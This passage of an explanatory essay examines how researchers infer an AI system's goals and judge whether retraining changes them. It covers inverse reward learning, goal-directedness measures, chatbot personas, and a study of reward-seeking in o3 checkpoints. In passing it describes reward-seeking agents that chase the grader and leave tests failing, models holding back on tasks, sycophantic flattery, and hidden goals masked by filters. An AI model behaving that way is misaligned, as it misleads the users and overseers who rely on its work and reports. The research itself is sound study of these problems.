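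The strictest assumption about the system's behaviour is that it always acts optimally, and this must hold exactly for the inferred reward to be reliable. Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that the system favours better actions to a degree set by the rationality parameter β, allows much more error. The inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the real system takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. If we also want the reward to rank all the other policies correctly, the assumption can be wrong only about the value of β.

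The third assumption, maximum causal entropy, also underlies MEG. For ranking policies, only the parameter that balances reward against randomness may be wrong.

None of the three is robust to a mistake about the discount rate or about where actions lead. Suppose a mouse takes a crumb one step away instead of a piece of cheese four steps away. An observer who assumes a discount rate (γ) of 0.9 will conclude the cheese is worth at most 1.4 crumbs to the mouse. If the mouse is more impatient, with a γ of 0.5, it might value the cheese at up to 8 crumbs. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily.

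Their standard is strict, since the inferred reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the real one. They expect that a slightly wrong discount rate would usually make the inferred reward only slightly wrong, but they did not analyse this. We don't know whether a language model has a discount rate or what it would be, so the mistake could be large.

### Predicting a system whose goal we know

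Even if we knew a system's goal and could rely on its competence, we might not be able to predict what it would do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a system that maximises a utility the observer can see. It has learnt exactly what its decisions lead to in its training environment, but the observer doesn't know what else the system believes about how the world works.

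Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. A helped all of these patients and B helped half. Suppose every patient takes a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

For the original 40%, the AI knows that A would help more patients than B, by a margin of 20% of all patients. For the other 60%, it has no data on what either treatment does at this blood pressure. It may believe that A would help all of them and B none, or the reverse. The overall advantage it expects from A could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive numbers, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

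If 90% of the training patients had been at that level, with the same success rates, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55. The observer could then have been sure that the AI would choose A. Past behaviour is a better guide to what a system will do in a new situation when the system has already met most of what is in it.

Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these limits. Observing a system that has learnt the effects of its decisions in several environments can narrow the range of decisions it might make. But if the observer and the system know only that the environment has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The same reasoning applies to some of a system's own judgments. For example, an observer can't infer from behaviour whether a system thinks its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to another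 group.

The limits also depend on knowing the goal. The system may have learnt to pursue something that only correlated with the observed utility in training, as the mouse that ran to the corner did. If a good test result has at least a 90% chance of matching the AI's own idea of a healthy patient, the lowest possible advantage for A falls from −0.4 to −0.64. Without any assumption about how test results relate to the AI's idea of health, past behaviour puts no limit on what the AI might prefer.

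This uncertainty is different from the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They allow any goal and any planner, while Bellot and colleagues fix both and vary only the system's beliefs. Someone trying to work out a chatbot's goal may face both kinds of uncertainty at once.

### Agent or device?

Several researchers have proposed measures that avoid some of these problems by adding assumptions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which they describe by what it optimises, and not a device, which they describe by a rule that takes it directly from inputs to outputs. If we start by thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

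P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average probability that agents with various goals would behave as observed, and M_d is the same average for devices.

In the general version of the measure, a goal or device whose description takes ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so simple ones count for much more. Orseau and colleagues think this fits our intuitions. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room at this temperature". For a network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights, which makes it a clear case of a system with a goal.

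The experiments used a grid with four coloured balloons, with one possible goal for each balloon and equal weight on each goal. The devices could react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, but that still allowed about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. Some paths looked more like an agent's and others more like a device's.

We can use their formulas to see why. Suppose the system moves nine squares in a straight line towards the red balloon, each move is the single best one, and the path fits no other goal well. This path has a probability of about 0.025 if the system is an agent and about 0.0045 if it is a device. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 85%, but it may be a device that just keeps going straight. Now suppose the path turns twice at junctions where the system could have gone straight. The path's probability if the system is a device falls to about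 0.00003, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to 99.9%.

A system's behaviour can show that it is probably an agent without settling which goal it has. Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If a mouse can only go left or right and always goes to the cheese, their formula gives the same score to an agent that wants the cheese and never errs as to one that wants to avoid it and always errs. The scores differ when there are four possible moves and only one is best, because an agent that always errs then has three wrong moves to choose from and is less likely to make the observed one each time.

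Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask where a policy is likely to have come from. We could pick a policy completely at random, or we could pick a reward at random and then find a nearly optimal policy for it. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

If both origins were equally likely to begin with, a policy's goal-directedness equals q / (1 − q), where q is the probability that the policy came from a reward. The researchers train a classifier to estimate q. If the estimate is 0.9, goal-directedness is 9. A stricter version uses rewards that are close to zero in most places, because earning them requires looking further ahead.

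One test of the idea used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy left the system in the same state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed did this less often and moved to states with more ways out. The measure assumes that goals resemble randomly chosen rewards, so it might give a low score to a system whose only goal was to stay where it was.

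Xu and Rivera then tried something similar with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies to predict one or ten random tokens in each text and others to predict every token, as a rough parallel to sparse and dense rewards. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the copies apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the style of training leaves a recognisable trace, though not necessarily a goal. Because the classifier relied on activations, this was no longer a test of behaviour alone.

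### Unwilling or unable?

To tell a system that isn't trying from one that lacks the ability, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures the ability independently and defines goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

where each score is an average over many attempts. Suppose that random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, that a model could reach 18 cm by using all its abilities, and that it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still get the top score of 1 if it makes full use of them.

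The researchers gave models four tasks with three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest tower it could from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Work out, from known heights, how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Work this out and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text |
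| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

The measurements were noisy, but a model could repeat them without limit. The researchers also tested each model on parts of the tasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block or building a specified tower, to find out what it was capable of. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

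They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but relied on a single measurement of each and built a worse tower than it could have. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the others when they also had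 to plan, which lowered their scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general about them. The Gemini models usually did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to organise the task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of the lower performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, but it still performed well below its ability.

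The measure assumes that models try their best on the separate parts. If a model holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score can also have more than one explanation. A model that stops measuring early may care little about the tower, or its training may have given it a competing aim, such as finishing quickly. The researchers acknowledge this and say they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Their method can therefore show how fully a model pursues an assigned task, but not whether it has a lasting goal that nobody assigned.

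### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes intervention part of its definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Rewiring the mouse so that its command for "left" takes it right tests for this.

The mouse can pass only if it has some way to adapt. If its context doesn't include the results of its earlier moves, we could retrain it with the new controls. But rewarding it for reaching cheese might give it the goal we wanted to detect. With a language model, we could describe the change in the prompt, but we would need to know whether the model believed us.

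Interventions can distinguish between goals that passive observation can't tell apart. If a mouse runs to cheese in the top-left corner in a thousand recordings, moving the cheese once can show whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues' observer could learn far more about the medical AI from an environment in which every patient's blood pressure was already at the new level. Passive observation might eventually provide such cases, but only if they happen to occur, whereas experimenters can create the ones they need.

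The makers of the retrained mouse could intervene to investigate whether it still wants cheese in the light but has become bad at getting it. They could put water in a lit room. If the mouse finds it easily, its trouble with cheese is not a general problem with navigating in the light. They could also swap its controls and let it see the results. If it soon learns to give the opposite commands and still keeps away from cheese in the light, it is avoiding cheese flexibly, which a broken habit can't explain.

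Someone could still insist that the mouse wants the cheese and that its errors adjust to every change so that they keep it away. No further test of its behaviour could refute this claim. The makers can reject it only by assuming that a mouse skilled enough to adapt its moves so well uses that skill to get what it wants.

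## What would count as a change of goal under each reading?

If the mouse's makers assume that a skilful mouse uses its skill to get what it wants, they can use their tests to argue about what it wants now. But to tell whether its goal has *changed*, they have to compare the mouse before and after retraining, and they need to know which differences count. If retraining only made the mouse slower or clumsier at corners, nobody would say that it wanted something new.

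### A different best prediction

On the stance reading, retraining changed the mouse's goal if a different goal now best predicts its behaviour over a stated range of situations. The makers should choose the range before they test, because the answer may be yes for a kitchen where the lamp is often on and no for a dark cellar. They should also list the goals they will compare, since they can find a better predictor than "get the cheese" only if somebody has thought of it. They also have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated goal.

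That last decision can determine the answer by itself. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time in the dark and 20% in the light, and one room in ten is lit. Adding "but avoid it in the light" to the goal of getting cheese improves the prediction by about 0.1 bits per trial. If the extra clause takes five bits to write down, the better predictions make up for its length after about 48 trials. If only one room in a hundred is lit, this takes about 420 trials. Someone summarising a day of the mouse's behaviour might therefore conclude that it still wants cheese, and someone summarising a year might conclude that its goal has changed, without either making a mistake.

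A different problem arises when two goals predict behaviour about equally well. "Being helpful" and "pleasing the user" may be nearly tied as predictors of a chatbot's answers, with one slightly more accurate for Monday's conversations and the other for Tuesday's. If the tie persists over the whole range of situations, there is no fact about which of the two goals the chatbot has, and a switch in which one predicts better after retraining doesn't show that its goal has changed. To avoid mistaking such a switch for a change of goal, developers can first measure how much the gap in accuracy varies between two batches of behaviour from the *same* version of the model. After retraining, the new goal should predict better than the old one by clearly more than that variation, and it should do so in situations where the two goals predict different actions.

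### A different state, or a different job

On the representational reading, retraining changed the goal if the state that played the role of the goal now represents a different outcome or no longer plays that role. The makers therefore have to find the state before they retrain the mouse. If they look inside only afterwards and find a state that represents cheese but doesn't affect the wheels, they can't tell whether it ever affected them.

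They also have to say what the role is, because a state that represents cheese could keep its content and causal power but change roles, for instance if it now made the mouse expect cheese instead of seek it.

Andreas (2022) suggests a way to distinguish beliefs from desires in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A belief is a part of the system's state that shares a lot of information with what the system has observed. A desire shares a lot of information with the system's actions but is independent of its observations. The mouse's record of where the cheese is would count as a belief, because it changes when somebody moves the cheese.

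This definition takes some care to apply to a single mouse. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a mouse always wants cheese, the state that represents this desire never varies, so H(X) is zero and the state has no mutual information with anything, including the mouse's actions. The definition works better for Andreas's own subject, text by many writers with different desires.

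Retraining can supply the missing variation. The makers can pool recordings from the old and new networks and look for a state that differs between the two, doesn't depend on where the cheese is, and predicts whether the mouse approaches the cheese. A newly added mechanism that blocks the old goal would also pass this test, so they would still have to edit each candidate state and see how the mouse behaves.

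Pooling the recordings also assumes that the makers can match states across the two versions, but the same pattern of activations could mean something different once the weights have changed. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic report that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model straight after pretraining typically still work after its later training, which suggests that its features keep their meanings. But the researchers also warn that states learnt from scratch in later training may be harder to interpret. If so, researchers would mostly find the states that had survived from pretraining.

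Some networks have no goal state to track. The box-pushing network's goal seemed to lie in how its weights build paths back from the targets, and a strict representationalist would say it had no goal for retraining to change. A state can also play the role of a goal only partly. If a state steers the mouse in half of all rooms, there may be no fact about whether it still plays that role.

### Different behaviour in the respects that matter

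On the dispositional reading, a claim about a model's goal summarises part of its policy. Retraining changes the goal if it changes the policy in the respects that the claim summarised. Nearly all retraining changes the probabilities of some outputs. A chatbot that uses fewer exclamation marks after retraining has a new policy, but the claim that it wants to please its users did not cover punctuation, so this difference alone does not change that goal.

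Someone using this criterion has to list the relevant respects in advance. For the mouse, these might be how often it ends up at the cheese, what it gives up to get there, and whether it looks for another route when a wall blocks the first. They also have to choose the contexts, set a threshold for how large a difference counts, and decide whether to include what the mouse would do if nothing masked its dispositions. Testing for a change is then simple in principle, since it means running both versions many times in the same contexts and comparing them.

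If the mouse still approaches cheese but no longer looks for detours, it has kept only part of the profile. On Schwitzgebel's view, there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether it still wants cheese.

Unlike the stance criterion, this one doesn't require us to say which goal fits best before and after the change. We could establish that a chatbot has stopped softening bad news without being able to name its old or new goal.

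### Five retrained systems

The criteria often give the same verdict, but not always. The table applies them to five cases.

| After retraining | Stance | Representational | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse avoids cheese, but only in the light | Changed, if enough lit rooms count | Unknown until someone looks inside | Changed in the light, kept in the dark |
| A reward-seeking coding agent has a new belief about what earns reward | Same, if the tests vary what it is told about the grader | Same | Same end, different means |
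| The mouse can no longer locate cheese from a distance | Same, if it still takes cheese right in front of it | Same, if the state would still steer it | Same, if the disposition depends on beliefs |
| The state that drove the mouse to cheese remains, but something blocks it everywhere | Changed | Same, if the state still does part of its job | Lost or masked, depending on the theory |
| The mouse behaves exactly as before, but by a new mechanism | Same | Depends on what the new mechanism represents | Same |

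For the mouse that avoids cheese in the light, the dispositional verdict is the easiest to defend, since it only describes what happened in each kind of room. The stance verdict is less secure, because the mouse may now believe that lit cheese is poisoned, in which case its belief has changed and its goal hasn't. A belief should change in response to evidence, so if the mouse's context includes the results of its earlier moves, its makers can let it taste harmless cheese in the light and see whether it comes back for more. They can't reach a representational verdict until they examine the network.

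Suppose a coding agent does whatever it believes the grader rewards. It used to believe that the grader rewards passing tests, but retraining has convinced it that the grader rewards short programs. It now writes shorter programs and leaves some tests failing.

If we look only at ordinary tasks, the agent seems to have started wanting brevity. We could test whether it wants brevity or reward by telling it that today's grader rewards speed, provided that it believes us. An agent that wants reward will now write fast programs, even if they are long, while an agent that wants brevity will keep writing short ones. Inside the network, the state that represents reward has kept its content and role, and the state that changed is one that evidence about the grader can correct.

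The agent has therefore kept its goal on all three readings, as long as the original claim was about what it ultimately seeks. A developer who said "it wants the tests to pass" was describing a means, which has since changed. So anyone who claims that retraining changed a goal should say whether that goal was an end or a means.

A mouse that can no longer locate cheese wanders as a mouse with no interest in cheese would. We don't say that a person who has lost their sense of smell has stopped wanting coffee, and the mouse's makers shouldn't say it has stopped wanting cheese if it still takes cheese placed right in front of it. A dispositionalist who defined the goal as "ends up at the cheese" would have to say that the mouse has lost the goal. That is a good reason to define the goal as going wherever the mouse *believes* the cheese is, as action-based theories of desire do.

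The readings give different answers if every behavioural test of the robot's goal requires the ability it has lost. The robot would then wander in the same way whether it wanted cheese or didn't care about it, so on the stance reading there is no fact about which is true. A representationalist can still edit a location for the cheese into the network and see whether the robot's wheels turn towards it.

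The same confusion arises with language models. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have meant the character to get it wrong, may not have known the correct figure, or may have used the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. They think a chatbot's strangest mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, usually come from the limits of the network. Similarly, a chatbot that gives more wrong answers after retraining may still have the goal of answering correctly.

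**The mouse with a blocked goal.** The readings disagree most about this case. If the block works in every room, attributing the goal of getting cheese no longer helps predict what the mouse does, so on the stance reading the mouse has lost that goal. On the representational reading, the answer depends on what the old internal state still does. People often want things that they never act on, because another desire is stronger. But a dieter who wants cake still notices the bakery and may give in when tired. If the mouse's old state still plans routes to the cheese, or controls the mouse's behavior whenever the block is weak, it still counts as a goal. If it becomes active near cheese but has no further effect, it is more like recognizing cheese than wanting it.

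Marks and colleagues describe how this might happen in a language model. A network trained never to output sexual content might still generate it internally, then filter it out before it reaches the output. On the dispositional reading, whether training changed the network's goal depends on whether part of a system can mask the system's own dispositions, hiding them without removing them. Choi and Handfield deny that this is possible, while other philosophers accept it.

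The disagreement shrinks if any prompt in the range of situations considered gets past the filter, because the predictions and the policy then both include the old behaviour. Further training that removed the filter is a different case, because it would change the weights and therefore the policy. The representational verdict is useful even to people who care only about behaviour, since an intact state behind the filter gives them a specific reason to worry about the next round of training.

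**The mouse with a new mechanism** has, by stipulation, the same policy as before in every possible context. Its goal is therefore unchanged for a dispositionalist, and also for an interpreter who, like Davidson's, may look only at behaviour. For a representationalist, the answer depends on the new mechanism. If a new state represents reaching the cheese and steers the wheels as the old one did, the mouse has the same goal, represented in a different place. If the mechanism just looks up a stored response to every situation, like Block's conversation machine, the mouse has lost its goal, although nobody could tell by watching it.

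In practice, nobody can check every context. If the old mechanism tracked cheese, the new one tracks anything yellow, and all the cheese in the tests was yellow, then testing with a lemon would reveal a difference in behaviour that the earlier tests missed. Finding a new mechanism is therefore a good reason to widen the tests, whichever reading one adopts.

### Which part of a chatbot has the goal?

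A mouse has one body and does one thing at a time, so it was clear what the goal belonged to. A chatbot's network may be holding thousands of conversations at once, playing a tutor in one and a pirate in another. The goal could belong to the network, to a character it produces, or to a single conversation, and retraining might change one of these but not the others.

Andreas gives the basic reason for doubting that it belongs to the network. The writers of a model's training text had different beliefs and desires, and one can picture each piece of text as coming about in three steps. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and then produces an utterance U. The probability of an utterance across all the writers is

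p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Pretraining teaches the network an approximation of p(U). The formula averages over the desires, so the result contains no single D that could be the network's own. But once the network has some text to continue, it can work out what sort of writer probably produced it and continue in that writer's manner.

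To demonstrate this, Andreas made up an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small language model trained on these articles, without author labels, produced articles in roughly the same proportions: 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second and 36% fitted only the third. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified which kind of author the model was imitating with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of its statements were consistent with that author's beliefs. The model could be quite consistent within a single article, even though it constantly contradicted itself across articles.

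Goals can vary with the context in the same way. Andreas discusses a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, although its weights were the same throughout.

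A network's ability to imitate people complicates the search for goals inside it. In a network trained on Amazon product reviews, Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or criticising the product. Fixing the unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Although the unit steered the output, it represented the intention of whichever reviewer the network was imitating. A researcher who finds a similar state in a chatbot has to ask whether the goal belongs to the chatbot or to a character it is imitating.

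### Role play and persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The network is a simulator with no beliefs or goals of its own, but the characters it plays, called simulacra, can at least appear to have them. The network does not settle on one character at the start. Like an improvising actor, it could still turn out to be playing any character that fits what it has said so far.

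Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well, so it had never chosen one. A developer could regenerate a chatbot's statements about what it wants in the same way. If it gives a different aim each time, the conversation had not determined one. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot could commit itself by writing the object down in a hidden monologue, and a model that reasons before answering can do this.

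They were writing about models straight after pretraining, and said that further training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. Marks and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't. In the persona selection model, pretraining gives the network a range of hypotheses about what the character called the Assistant is like, and later training works like evidence that raises some and lowers others. Written as Bayes' rule, for a training example in which the Assistant gives the answer y to the input x,

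P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

Imagine that the network initially gives a probability of 90% to a helpful Assistant, 7% to a careless one and 3% to a malicious one. It is then trained on an example in which the Assistant inserts a security flaw into a program without being asked. Suppose the chance of doing this is 1% for the helpful character, 20% for the careless one and 60% for the malicious one. The probabilities become about 22%, 34% and 44%. If the user had asked for a flawed program, all three characters might have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. Real training works in much smaller steps, but this is how Marks and colleagues explain why training on insecure code can make a model hostile in unrelated conversations, and why it doesn't if the prompt requests the insecure code.

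On this account, retraining can change which character appears without changing what the network can produce. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The Assistant did not appear, and the model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a model does straight after pretraining. But later training adds some abilities, such as using the developer's format for calling software tools, so it may also expand the range of what a network can produce.

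### A new character or a new aim?

The distinction matters for anyone judging whether retraining has worked. In a context c, the chance that a chatbot gives the answer y is

P(y | c) = Σ P(k | c) × P(y | c, k)

where k stands for the various characters that it might play. Retraining can change the first factor, which is how likely each character is to appear, or the second, which is what each character does.

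Suppose a chatbot plays either a flatterer, who praises a weak manuscript 90% of the time, or a critic, who praises it 10% of the time. The flatterer appears in 70% of conversations, so the chatbot praises the manuscript 66% of the time. After retraining, that falls to 18%. The flatterer may now appear in just 10% of conversations and be as insincere as before, or it may still appear in 70% but have become more honest, praising the manuscript about 21% of the time. The developers can't tell which happened from these conversations alone.

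Developers could test whether retraining changed the flatterer or only which character appears by starting the conversation with several gushing replies, so that the flatterer almost certainly continues it. If retraining affected only which character appears, praise should return to about 90%. If it changed how the flatterer behaves, praise should stay near 21%. The test isn't perfect, because the chatbot might treat the gushing replies as evidence of what the user wants, and a real network's characters are not neatly separate. Still, it would give developers some idea of how easily the old behaviour could come back.

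If praise returns, whether the chatbot's goal changed depends on what "the chatbot" refers to. The character users normally meet now has a different goal from the one they used to meet, while the flatterer still has its original goal. The network's policy has changed in ordinary conversations but not in those that begin with flattery, much like the mouse's policy in lit and dark rooms.

### Could the network have goals of its own?

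Marks and colleagues describe several ways the network might relate to its characters. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it. At the other, it resembles an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and only the characters have goals. In between, the network might have learnt a simple way of choosing characters. For example, if developers trained a chatbot to keep users talking, the network could learn to present each user with whichever character held their attention. The goal of keeping users talking would then predict the system's behaviour across conversations very well, even if none of the characters had that goal.

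Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use interpretationism to decide whether to attribute a mind to the network or the character. They imagine Roberta and Callum playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen and the bard want, but we can predict it equally well from what Roberta and Callum want, together with their beliefs about their characters. The players' desires and beliefs also explain what happens when one of them stops to argue about the rules. The queen therefore has no mind of her own, because attributing minds only to the two players explains more than also attributing minds to their characters.

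Keeling and Street think an interpretationist can plausibly attribute beliefs and desires to a chatbot's character but not to the network. They argue that several different models may contribute to a single conversation, and that outside conversations a network produces text, such as the continued computer file, that no set of desires would help us predict. Shanahan and colleagues agree about the network but regard the character's goals as role play, which they say makes little practical difference once a chatbot can send emails or move money.

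The argument would reverse if researchers found a network-level goal like the example's goal of keeping users talking, since the network would then be in Roberta's position. Marks and colleagues report one result that hints at something beyond the Assistant. They wrote a message in which a *user* promises to set one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. When heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It leaned towards the Assistant's preferred task across 50 versions of the message, while the same model before its later training was typically close to even.

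The Assistant wasn't speaking, so its preferences had somehow affected text it didn't write. This might reflect a goal of the network, or a habit of prediction if the later training consisted mostly of conversations about acceptable tasks and the network learnt to predict them. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations provide much evidence either way.

### Can a conversation change its mind?

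David Chalmers defends a third candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which Congdon (2025) quotes at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether chatbots really want anything by speaking of quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as desiring it. This definition keeps the stance reading's test but drops the claim that passing it is all there is to having a desire. Chalmers admits that quasi-desires are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has them.

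Chalmers attributes the quasi-desires to a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. He chooses the thread over a single instance because some services switch between models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He rules out a particular piece of hardware because one reply may come from one machine and the next from another.

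*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the virtual instance instead, and accepts that a conversation that switches models can involve more than one mind. Congdon has doubts about both. A user can tell a helpful chatbot to play a villain, or to act like a program that only outputs code, and everything it seemed to want disappears although the history continues. He also expects that two models alternating tokens would still write coherent replies, which makes it hard to say where one thread ends and another begins. He suggests it may be better to say that AI systems predict and steer than that they believe and desire.

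Whether retraining can change a chatbot's goal depends on whether the goal belongs to the thread or the virtual instance. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user one evening, and the developer retrains the model overnight. When she continues the conversation in the morning, the chatbot is frank. If the goal belongs to the thread, the same individual's goal has changed from pleasing her to being honest. If it belongs to the virtual instance, no individual's goal has changed, because a new instance has replaced the first and is continuing from the transcript.

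Most users would have started a new conversation. In that case, no thread or instance has a different goal from the day before, and retraining has changed only the goal the next one will have.

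## What do studies of retrained models show?

A coding agent that wants to satisfy its grader, the program that scores its work, will usually write the same code as one that wants to do what its users ask, because graders mostly reward what users ask for. If retraining turned one kind of agent into the other, developers might not notice even if they compared thousands of ordinary answers from before and after. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes.

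The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may score the model in training or in a test, or monitor it in use. This definition combines the representational and dispositional readings. It excludes a model that has only picked up habits that happen to earn reward, because such a model need not represent the grader. But the experiments measure only how behaviour changes with belief, and the researchers infer the representation from that.

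### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, so Højmark and colleagues choose which belief to give the model. If it has learnt that its grader prefers one style of code and its users prefer another, it can't satisfy both, and its choice shows which preference it gives more weight.

The researchers could have described these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description, or might recognise it as a test. In one such test, a model sided with the users, as an aligned model would, but it did so because it expected graders to reward that answer, a reason only a reward-seeker would have.

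The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, training a model on invented documents so that it treats their claims as true. They wrote a description of a fictional world, and a language model turned it into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles. The documents described what the grader or the users preferred but not how AI models responded, because a model might have imitated a described response without caring about the grader.

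An early version of the method described only one authority's preference, and it didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an invented EU law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model whose goal was to please its users could likewise infer the users' preferences from the grader's. The final version therefore always describes two authorities whose preferences conflict.

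It compares two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature *f* and that another authority D prefers the opposite, written ¬*f*. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's code has the feature, the gap is

R(G prefers *f*, D prefers ¬*f*) − R(G prefers ¬*f*, D prefers *f*)

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the other authority has more influence on the model. A gap of zero could mean that neither authority influences the model or that both do equally, so the gap measures only their relative influence. The researchers often report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

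The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and neither option made the code work better. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the EU law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the gaps always identified the authority that the copy had been trained to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about how to build a list, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

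The copy trained to please users did worse, still leaning slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, and the training moved it towards users, but not far enough to reverse this. A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than the gap itself, so the method suits before-and-after comparisons. The researchers also warn that this brief training probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences, so the check may reveal little about goals that a model acquires over a long training run.

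### Did o3 become more of a reward-seeker?

For a more realistic case, the researchers used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These were copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers retrained each checkpoint 36 times, once for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the retrained models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

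The later checkpoints sided with the grader more often when it disagreed with users, the leadership or the law. When those three disagreed with each other, the gaps between them stayed small and changed comparatively little. The training apparently made the model more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authorities in general.

The small gaps in the other conflicts do not rule out every alternative explanation. If o3 had favoured the grader all along and the later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents, the grader's advantage would still have grown, and conflicts between authorities that o3 favoured equally would still have produced no gap. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

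The increase was large on the short programming problems and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on another set that mixed coding with moral dilemmas, and for some pairs of authorities there was no clear increase. The models may have been less inclined to seek reward in those settings, or they may have failed to recall what they had read.

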